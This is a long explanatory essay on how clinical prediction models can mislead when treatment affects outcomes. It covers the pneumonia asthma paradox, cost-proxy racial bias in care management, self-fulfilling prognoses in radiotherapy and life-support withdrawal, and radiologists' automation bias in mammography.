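Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but that the gap was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 hospital patients. The larger gap probably overstates what the team gave up. It comes from a smaller dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.774 when they built the models from 1,601 patients, but 0.829 when they used only 800, against 0.862 for the network. More data should not normally make a model worse, and the researchers suspected that the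 method of selecting variables was the cause. The rule program, whose output is also readable, reached 0.851 with all 1,601 patients, and the difference from the network's 0.863 could have been due to chance. Using a readable model may therefore have lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.03 rather than 0.09.

With newer methods it may be smaller still. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up a score for each finding, but the score can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Their version also includes some pairs of findings:

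risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

A risk score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% probability of death, and a finding that adds 1 to the score raises this to about 23%. Each function can be drawn as a graph, or as a coloured map if it covers a pair of variables, so a doctor can inspect the whole model. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

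The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get more treatment and get it earlier. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for urea, a blood test of kidney function, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well. The prediction was therefore based partly on doctors' judgement, as it was in the first Epic sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders.

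### The limits of reading a model

An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home, so the expert cannot use them to estimate how much higher the line should be. Deleting the graph gives a patient with asthma the same score as a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma makes home treatment more dangerous. If the team removed asthma from the inputs and refitted the model, some of the effect might move to wheezing, another of the 46 findings.

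Experts are also likely to question only the graphs that look wrong. Cancer raised the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. But if hospitals gave patients with cancer extra treatment, their risk at home could be much higher than the graph shows, and experts could not tell this from its shape.

In slides for a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even a model with an AUC of 0.95 on a million patients would be unsafe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports making expert review and editing a minimum requirement, but a hospital would still need evidence about patients treated at home to find out whether the edited model is safe.

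The smaller dataset covered 2,287 people with pneumonia, including some treated at home, and the team had planned to use it to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital. Yet when Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 how much money their neural network could save, they relied on the old assumption again. They looked at "dire outcomes", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. Doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of them had a dire outcome. The network would have sent 394 home, and five of those had a dire outcome too. The researchers estimated that the saving would be about $1.5 billion a year if emergency departments across the country followed the network's recommendations, apparently without harm to patients.

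But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital. The paper's figures imply that three of these 132 had a dire outcome despite hospital care, compared with two of the 262 whom the doctors also treated at home. The numbers are tiny, but the whole saving depends on sending patients like those 132 home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody knows what would have happened to them at home.

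They also had some grounds for optimism, because the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk and considered many other characteristics. They cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources, with no adverse effect on patients' well-being. A model built on hospital patients can therefore be a reasonable guide for many people. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived such a rule from the same number of inpatients, and the rule went on to predict deaths well in the smaller dataset, which included people treated at home. The assumption is most dangerous for patients who are at low risk because of their hospital treatment, and a high AUC does not show who they are.

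### Three ways to handle treatment

The same problem can arise whenever someone uses a prediction to decide on a treatment that affects the predicted outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues divide models into those that include treatment as an input, those that use data only from treated or only from untreated patients, and those that ignore treatment.

PREDICT, the New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, belongs to the first group. It gave the woman in the earlier example a five-year risk of 11% with blood-pressure drugs entered and 8% without them. To see why she should not stop taking them, suppose there are two kinds of women who look identical to the model. (The 16% below is invented.)

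| | Risk without the drugs | Risk with the drugs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of high blood pressure | 16% | 11% | Take the drugs |
| No such history | 8% | – | Do not take them |

The model has no input for past high blood pressure, so it compares the 11% in the first row with the 8% in the second, which is the risk for a woman who never had high blood pressure. If the woman has had it and stops the drugs, her risk will rise to 16%. The model cannot produce that figure because no one in the data has her history and goes without the drugs.

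Statisticians call this confounding. Something that influences who gets the treatment, here a history of high blood pressure, also influences the outcome. Adding that history to the inputs would help, but more inputs don't always improve a model. A British study of 17 million adults modelled deaths from COVID-19, and current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were in a similar condition, and this hid part of the harm.

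There may have been a second distortion. Non-smokers with lung disease must have got it for some other reason, such as a genetic weakness, which might also make COVID-19 more deadly. This would make them look worse by comparison with smokers who had lung disease. The study warned against reading its results as cause and effect, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

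Using only untreated patients does not solve the problem. If PREDICT's developers had left out everyone on blood-pressure drugs, their model would still have given the woman a risk of about 8%, because the remaining patients would have been those whose doctors saw no need for the drugs.

Models built only on treated patients have the opposite gap, because they cannot estimate a patient's risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been connected to the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to connect new patients. A patient with a 60% risk of dying on ECMO would have much to gain from it if the risk without it were 95%, even though the 60% alone might make the patient seem a poor candidate.

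QRISK3 illustrates the third approach. It estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and British general practitioners use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored that some people in their data started statins during those ten years, so the model estimates risk under usual care, which includes the chance of getting statins later.

Suppose that people with a certain profile have a risk of 11% without statins, that half of them soon start taking the drugs, and that statins reduce the risk by a quarter. The observed risk is then:

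0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 8.25% ≈ 9.6%

If doctors offer statins to patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, a new patient with this profile would just miss being offered them, although their risk without treatment is above 10%. The error here is modest. It would be smaller if people started statins late in the period, and larger if the treatment were more effective or more people received it.

A high predicted risk under usual care can also lead a doctor to treat a patient more aggressively, even though it does not show whether more aggressive treatment would help.

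The pneumonia models combined the second and third approaches, since they used only hospital patients and did not account for which of them had gone to intensive care. Any model that influences treatment can also become outdated through its own use, because usual care changes once doctors follow it. A prediction of a poor outcome can also come true because doctors withheld treatment.

### Prediction under intervention

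Predictions under intervention give a doctor the patient's risk with the treatment and without it, and the difference between the two is the expected benefit. In symbols, where *x* is what the model knows about the patient, an ordinary model that includes treatment estimates:

P(outcome | *x*, untreated)

This is the risk among similar people who happened to go untreated. The prediction under intervention is:

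P(outcome if untreated | *x*)

The second quantity is the risk if all similar people went untreated, including those whom doctors would normally treat. In the blood-pressure example, if the two kinds of women are equally common, the first quantity is 8% and the second is 12%, the average of 16% and 8%. If the model also included this woman's history of high blood pressure, the second would be 16%.

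The simplest source of such predictions is a randomised trial. Treatment is assigned at random, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, and ordinary statistical methods can estimate the risk in each. But trials often exclude older or sicker patients, and most are too small to give reliable estimates for many kinds of people.

The alternative is to use ordinary medical records. According to van Geloven and colleagues, these must contain the usual predictors, anything else that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and when patients started and stopped treatment. Some of these influences change over time. For example, a rise in blood pressure in the third year may lead a doctor to prescribe a drug in the fourth.

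Estimating the effects of treatment from records also requires several assumptions. The records must include every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Some patients of each kind must have received each option. In the pneumonia project, if nearly everyone with asthma went to intensive care, no statistical method could recover their risk at home from the data. The treatment in the records must also be much the same as the one being considered. "Treated at home" could involve a daily visit from a nurse or no visits at all.

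A serious objection is that nobody can fully check these assumptions. Researchers can see whether each kind of patient received both options, but they cannot use the records to measure the effect of something the records leave out. Nor can they just compare the predictions with what happened, because each patient's outcome is known only with the treatment or only without it. Testing the model on records requires the same kind of assumptions as building it. A doctor might trust a prediction under intervention more than it deserves because it appears to answer the right question.

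The objection is sound, but it also applies to ordinary models. A doctor who sends a patient home because the patient's predicted risk in hospital is low assumes that being in hospital made no difference to that risk. This assumption is stronger than the ones above, and the doctor may not realise they are making it. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend a randomised impact study as the final test, which can show whether the model improves patients' outcomes even if some of its assumptions remain in doubt. They also suggest limiting ordinary prediction models to other purposes, such as planning care or helping patients prepare for what is likely to happen.

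### Predicting cost to find need

The second case involves care-management programmes, in which American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but this team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and data on the patients' later health and costs. They followed 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

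The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

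The algorithm was built to predict total medical costs, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Someone who checked calibration by race, using costs as the outcome, would have found little wrong.

Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic, even with insurance, which everyone in the study had. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. An algorithm that correctly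 predicted lower spending would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

Predicting costs made some sense because insurance claims record them precisely, sicker people do usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

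Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the gap in illness to estimate how much it mattered. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity but does not predict what a better algorithm would do, because the swaps used race and the patients' actual illnesses.

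The researchers also built new algorithms that a health system could use in practice. They trained each one in the same way but to predict a different outcome, then tested it on patients they had held back. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-condition algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost algorithm. This difference might matter to a health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients, but it matters much less to one that wants to find ill patients.

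Review by doctors did little to correct the algorithm's error, although they could consider patients from the 55th percentile upwards and knew things about them that the algorithm did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within the range of chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. Administrative rules and patients' choices also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not wholly responsible.

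### Wrong treatment, wrong outcome

The pneumonia models predicted a relevant outcome, death, but they estimated the risk for patients treated in hospital, when doctors needed to know the risk of treating them at home. The care-management algorithm predicted the wrong outcome, cost, although the programme was supposed to find people who needed care.

Predicting the wrong outcome is easier to detect and fix than missing data. Obermeyer and colleagues had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs, so they could compare the scores with both and train a new model on the better target. The pneumonia team could not do the same for patients with asthma, because their deaths at home were not in the records. More data from the same hospitals would not have included them.

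Correcting the outcome that a model predicts can also leave the other error in place. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care. A patient with eight chronic conditions may already see several specialists and gain little from another nurse. Another patient with only three may gain a lot because they are about to stop taking insulin. Even a model that predicts illness perfectly cannot show which of these patients would gain more. A health system would need to predict each patient's health with and without the programme to find out.

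## Accurate prognoses that harm patients when used to withhold treatment

A hospital can miss mistakes like these even if it checks whether a model's predictions still come true after it starts using the model, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. When doctors follow a model and withhold a treatment that works, patients can die as a result, and the model's AUC can still go up.

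### The radiotherapy clinic

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy, which does not aim to cure, to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise treating fewer people. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Researchers use the centre's old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them.

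But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now gives radiotherapy to patients who gain nothing from it and withholds it from those who would benefit.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Radiotherapy does not change survival for patients with slow tumours, but it raises six-month survival for those with fast tumours from 30% to 50%.

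| | Slow tumours: survived / died | Fast tumours: survived / died | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 60% |
| Only slow tumours treated | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 50% |

The model gives only two different scores, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors with the higher score, and specificity is the share of non-survivors with the lower score.

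AUC before: ½ × (70/120 + 50/80) ≈ 0.60

AUC after: ½ × (70/100 + 70/100) = 0.70

When 20 more patients die within six months, the model appears more accurate because it had already given those patients the lower score. If they had survived, its measured performance would have been worse.

The model correctly ranked patients by how long they would live with radiotherapy. But the centre needed to know how much longer radiotherapy would help them live, which requires a prediction under intervention. With that information, it could have withheld treatment from the slow group instead, halving the number of people treated without shortening anyone's life.

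### Harmful and self-fulfilling

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define these ideas precisely. Let *x* be the type of patient, here slow or fast, and *f*(*x*) the model's predicted probability of the outcome. A policy π(*x*) equals 1 if patients of that type get the treatment and 0 if they do not. The centre's old policy and its new threshold policy, with a cut-off λ, are:

π₀(*x*) = 1 for every *x*

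π_f(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) > λ, and 0 otherwise

The model predicts 0.7 for slow tumours and 0.5 for fast ones, so a cut-off of 0.6 produces the policy in the example.

A model is harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. When the outcome is survival, this means:

P_f(survival | *x*) < P₀(survival | *x*)

For fast tumours, 0.30 is less than 0.50, so the model is harmful. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before:

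AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)

Under this technical definition, even a model that changes nothing counts as self-fulfilling, because its AUC stays the same. In ordinary speech, a prophecy is self-fulfilling when acting on it makes it come true.

### When harm and a good AUC go together

The first theorem assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients has not changed. Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group, so only that group's outcomes can change.

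Suppose doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good prognosis. If the treatment was helping the patients who no longer receive it, they will do worse. They already had the worse prognosis, so the gap in outcomes between the two groups widens and the model's AUC always rises, however well or badly the model performed before deployment.

The reverse can also happen, with a helpful model appearing to get worse. Take a model that predicts heart attacks, and suppose no one has been getting a preventive drug. Of 100 low-risk patients 10 have a heart attack, and of 100 high-risk patients 30 do. (These numbers are invented too.) Doctors start giving the drug to the high-risk group and halve its heart attacks to 15. The AUC falls:

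AUC before: ½ × (30/40 + 90/160) ≈ 0.66

AUC after: ½ × (15/25 + 90/175) ≈ 0.56

A hospital that looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that had prevented 15 heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC would mean in each version of their setting:

| Policy before | Who gets treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Only those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
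| Treat no one | Only those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Only those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

They suggest using this to review a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper testing, and advise against relying on it for new models.

They also calculated results for many combinations of risk and treatment effect to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models need unusual conditions. They found such models even where the treatment was beneficial on average, had no extreme effect, and helped both groups to a similar degree. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculations cannot show how often the problem occurs in real hospitals.

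Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that their results offer a new way to interpret the Michigan study of the Epic sepsis alarm, since an alarm's AUC could be low because it prevented some of the cases it predicted. This is possible in principle, but the different definitions of sepsis explain much of the gap between Michigan's AUC and Epic's, and there is little sign that the alarm prevented enough cases to explain the rest.

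### A model that stays well calibrated

Checking calibration would have revealed something at the radiotherapy centre. The model predicted 50% survival for fast tumours, and after deployment only 30% of those patients survived. The second theorem shows that such a gap is bound to appear. In each group, the change in survival is the change in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect:

P_f(survival | *x*) − P₀(survival | *x*) = (π_f(*x*) − π₀(*x*)) × (effect of treatment in group *x*)

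For fast tumours, the right-hand side is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20. It is zero only if the group's treatment has not changed or the treatment has no effect on that group. A model that was well calibrated on the old records therefore stays well calibrated only if its use has not changed any group's chance of the outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is right when doctors use the model to change the outcome it predicts, such as a heart attack, but too strong when they have another aim, such as avoiding side effects. If the centre had withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, 100 people would have avoided the side effects, while survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained well calibrated.

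Monitoring calibration is therefore more informative than monitoring the AUC alone, but a gap between predicted and observed survival is hard to interpret. Survival might also have dropped to 30% because the centre had started to receive sicker patients. A common recommendation is to update a drifting model on recent data, but here that would remove the warning. The updated model would predict 30% survival for fast tumours, which is correct as long as the centre does not treat them. It would be well calibrated again, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger.

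### More realistic settings

Doctors usually treat some patients and not others. Suppose half the patients in each group used to get radiotherapy, which helps a little with slow tumours and a lot with fast ones. If the centre now treats all the slow tumours and none of the fast ones, survival rises among patients with slow tumours and falls among those with fast ones. The AUC rises, but it doesn't show whether the losses outweigh the gains, so the table above no longer applies.

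The second theorem also becomes weaker with more features. Its proof requires each score to belong to one type of patient, which is always the case when there are only two types and two scores. A realistic model gives the same score to many kinds of patients. If doctors stop treating everyone with a score of 50%, some patients may avoid a treatment that was hurting them while others lose one that was keeping them alive. These effects could cancel out and leave the model well calibrated, even though its use had changed who survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features and mixed treatment policies to future work.

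Some other recent papers make fewer assumptions about past treatment but need data from a randomised trial. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) considers how to evaluate a model when treatment altered some trial patients' outcomes. Averaging the AUCs from the treated and untreated groups gives a biased estimate of performance and can favour the wrong model. The paper's method instead reweights the treated patients to approximate what would have happened without treatment. This measures more fairly how well the model predicts untreated risk, but it does not measure whether using the model helps patients.

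*Just Trial Once* (2025) considers a hospital that has tested a model in a trial and wants to replace it with an updated version. Where both versions make the same recommendation for a patient, the trial's results can be reused, provided certain assumptions hold. Where the new version recommends something that no model in the trial recommended for such a patient, researchers know only that the outcome lies between the best and the worst possible. They can then calculate a range for the average outcome under the new version, which is likely to be wider the more often that version departs from the tested one.

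A different approach is to model the effect of the prediction itself. In simulations, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that accounting for which prediction a patient had already received could greatly improve accuracy. It also uses palliative care to show why accuracy is not enough, because doctors there want to improve a patient's quality of life, and an accurate forecast of a bad outcome does not do so.

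### Withdrawing life support

The loop occurs in intensive care. Doctors there usually base a prognosis on examinations and tests rather than on a single algorithm, but an algorithm trained on their records will learn from their decisions.

When a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest or a severe head injury, doctors often have to tell the family whether recovery is likely. If they expect a poor outcome, the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. The death appears to confirm the prognosis even if it was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) is concerned less with the ethics of such errors than with the damage to doctors' knowledge, since doctors can't learn from mistakes they don't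 discover.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions that change the patient's outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw a ventilator because of a poor prognosis, and the patient would have died within days even with it, the prediction did not change the outcome. But the hospital's records look the same for a patient who would have woken up if ventilation had continued.

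*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) used specialists' judgements to estimate how many patients might have recovered. The study covered 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died, and whether they could have recovered was uncertain. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps because doctors had held back intensive treatment.

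Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each of the 1,431 cases, including brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each specialist separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist thought so | All specialists thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
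| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

For 64% of these patients, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, but the median estimate was below 1%. The 64% therefore does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The results suggest that most of the deaths were unavoidable but that a minority of patients had a real chance.

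Nobody can check the estimates against what would have happened. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where the same loop operates. They did recognise clear recoveries. When the researchers concealed the outcomes of 30 patients who had done well, the specialists gave each of them at least a 25% chance of recovery. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients were more pessimistic than outsiders. This might reflect better knowledge of the care available there, or habits that the loop had reinforced.

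Doctors may also withdraw life support too early to know whether a patient would have woken up. When they withdrew it because of a poor neurological prognosis, the median time was 76 hours after the cardiac arrest. Among the patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake up.

The uncertainty is also a problem for training a model on these records. The share of patients with a good outcome is 26% if every uncertain death counts as a poor outcome, and 86% if every one counts as a possible recovery. Both extremes are implausible, but no one can determine the true share from the records alone.

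Research on head injuries raises similar concerns. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) describes a study of 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres, which compared patients whose doctors withdrew life support with similar patients who stayed on it. More than 40% of the survivors who had stayed on life support regained at least some independence within six months. But doctors may have withdrawn support because they saw signs of a worse injury that weren't in the records, or because they knew the patients would not have wanted to continue.

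The IMPACT calculator uses early examinations, scans and blood tests to estimate a head-injury patient's risk of death or severe disability. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that some patients with a high predicted risk later became independent. Some such recoveries would be expected even if the calculator were accurate, since one in ten patients with a 90% risk should avoid both outcomes. The more serious concern is that its developers intended it for designing clinical trials, and UPMC cautions against using it to decide one person's care. In the same study, more than a third of patients who were fully dependent after three months had regained at least partial independence by two years.

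### Prognoses that hold up

Some grim prognoses are correct, even though withdrawing life support because of a prognosis can make it come true. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. It excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks, so the usual tests were much less likely to bring about the outcomes they predicted.

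A year later, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome. Single tests in the first week were sometimes misleading. Eye reflexes were absent in 5 of 29 patients who went on to do well, and recordings of brain activity showed the most worrying patterns in 2 of 19. But none of the 16 patients with at least two bad signs in the second week had a good outcome. Studies from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal of life support was less likely to distort the results, also found that no patient had a good outcome when two of the recommended tests predicted a poor one.

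This is good evidence that careful prognosis is possible, although 16 patients are too few to rule out a recovery rate of 5%. The approach also left many cases unresolved, because fewer than a quarter of the patients with a poor outcome had two bad signs. A doctor who dismissed the prognosis of a patient with two bad signs as a self-fulfilling prophecy would probably be trusting sound evidence too little, while one who withdrew support because of a single early test would be trusting that test too much.

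Machine learning could make the loop harder to escape. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) points out that a model can learn doctors' past pessimism from their records, and its predictions can then reinforce that pessimism. A model can also start a new loop with a wrong prediction, or preserve a judgement that was once correct after advances in medicine have made it wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, the heart-lung machine. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and this excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improves enough to save many of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives ECMO.

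To weaken the loop, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. Trials can also delay the decision to withdraw life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial after cardiac arrest, does not allow doctors to withdraw life support on a presumed poor prognosis until a formal assessment at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. The assessing doctor does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. These rules prevent hasty decisions, but the prognosis may still lead to later deaths.

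### Testing the effect on patients

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that the FDA describes in its guiding principles for medical machine learning seems to focus on predictive performance, and the European Medicines Agency's reflection paper recommends monitoring only predictive performance. The radiotherapy centre could have passed such monitoring with a rising AUC while more of its patients died.

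A more useful check would track each patient group's treatment and outcomes. It would have shown the centre that patients with fast-growing tumours were no longer getting radiotherapy and that their survival had dropped from 50% to 30%. But comparing results before and after a model's introduction can mislead, because staff, other treatments and the mix of patients may have changed at the same time.

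Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, which would give the model to randomly chosen doctors or clinics. Suppose 40 cancer centres took part and half used the radiotherapy model. If the invented figures held everywhere, six-month survival would be about 50% in the centres with the model and 60% in the others. Researchers could see the harm without knowing the model's AUC or why the patients were dying. They would need roughly 400 patients in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients within a centre tended to have similar outcomes. They should also record side effects, since the centres adopted the model to reduce them.

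A randomized trial of a prognostic model compares it with current practice, so the trial can miss errors that both share. Suppose some intensive care units were randomly assigned a model that predicts recovery from coma. If doctors with and without the model withdrew life support from the same kinds of patients on the third day, survival would be equal in the two groups, even if some of those patients would have woken up on the fifth. To detect this error, researchers would have to compare units that waited longer before withdrawing life support with units that did not.

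## Radiologists misled by wrong suggestions in mammography

Image reading is well suited to experiments on automation bias because a radiologist who gets advice about a mammogram can check it against the image. Researchers can choose images whose correct reading they already know, attach a wrong suggestion, and count how often readers go along with it.

### The first generation of software

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, before the current wave of AI. The software marked spots that might be cancer for the radiologist to evaluate. Medicare increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and according to NEJM Clinician, almost three quarters of American screening mammograms eventually involved it. CAD cost over $400 million a year.

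The evidence behind this was thin. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports a laboratory test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed. They caught the cancer in 42% of readings with the software and 32% without it, but they also recalled more women who did not have cancer (24% compared with 17%). The software marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. In ordinary screening, about five women in 1,000 have a cancer that radiologists can find, so nearly all of the software's marks are false and radiologists soon have good reason to ignore them.

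Larger studies of everyday practice found no benefit. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which used CAD. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with the software, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, and the rate of cancer detection did not change. Fenton and colleagues thought the technology had spread on "tentative" evidence partly because the FDA had approved it and insurers paid for it, according to MDedge. A follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms found a much smaller drop in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, but again no gain in sensitivity. A comparison of 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009 also found no improvement in accuracy.

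These results come from older software. Current systems use neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms and are much more accurate, so radiologists have more reason to follow them, but wrong advice can also do more harm.

### Wrong suggestions on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a supposed AI system. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. For each mammogram, it suggested a category on BI-RADS before the radiologist chose one. BI-RADS is a standard scale that runs from nothing abnormal to a very high suspicion of cancer and helps doctors decide what to do next.

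The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms. Among the other 40, they were wrong for 12.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, inexperienced readers typically got two or three right, and very experienced readers got five or six. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped most when the AI suggested too high a category. The researchers measured how strongly these suggestions biased readers' ratings, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers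 and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

The radiologists were not simply obeying, since they chose a different and wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right. If the percentages in the table hold for the 40 later mammograms, their overall accuracy was roughly:

Inexperienced: 0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8% ≈ 62%

Very experienced: 0.7 × 82.3% + 0.3 × 45.5% ≈ 71%

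Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced readers scored lower because they rejected some good advice as well as accepting most of the bad. They had trouble telling the two apart, and trusting the AI less overall would not have fixed that.

### Why readers go along

The tool was right on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. By Laplace's rule, someone who has no idea how accurate a tool is and then sees it get ten out of ten cases right should expect it to be right about 92% of the time, or (10 + 1)/(10 + 2). On the later mammograms it was right only 70% of the time. Without feedback, a radiologist could notice the change only by confidently disagreeing with the tool. Some of what looks like bias may therefore have been a sensible inference from the first ten mammograms, which were misleading.

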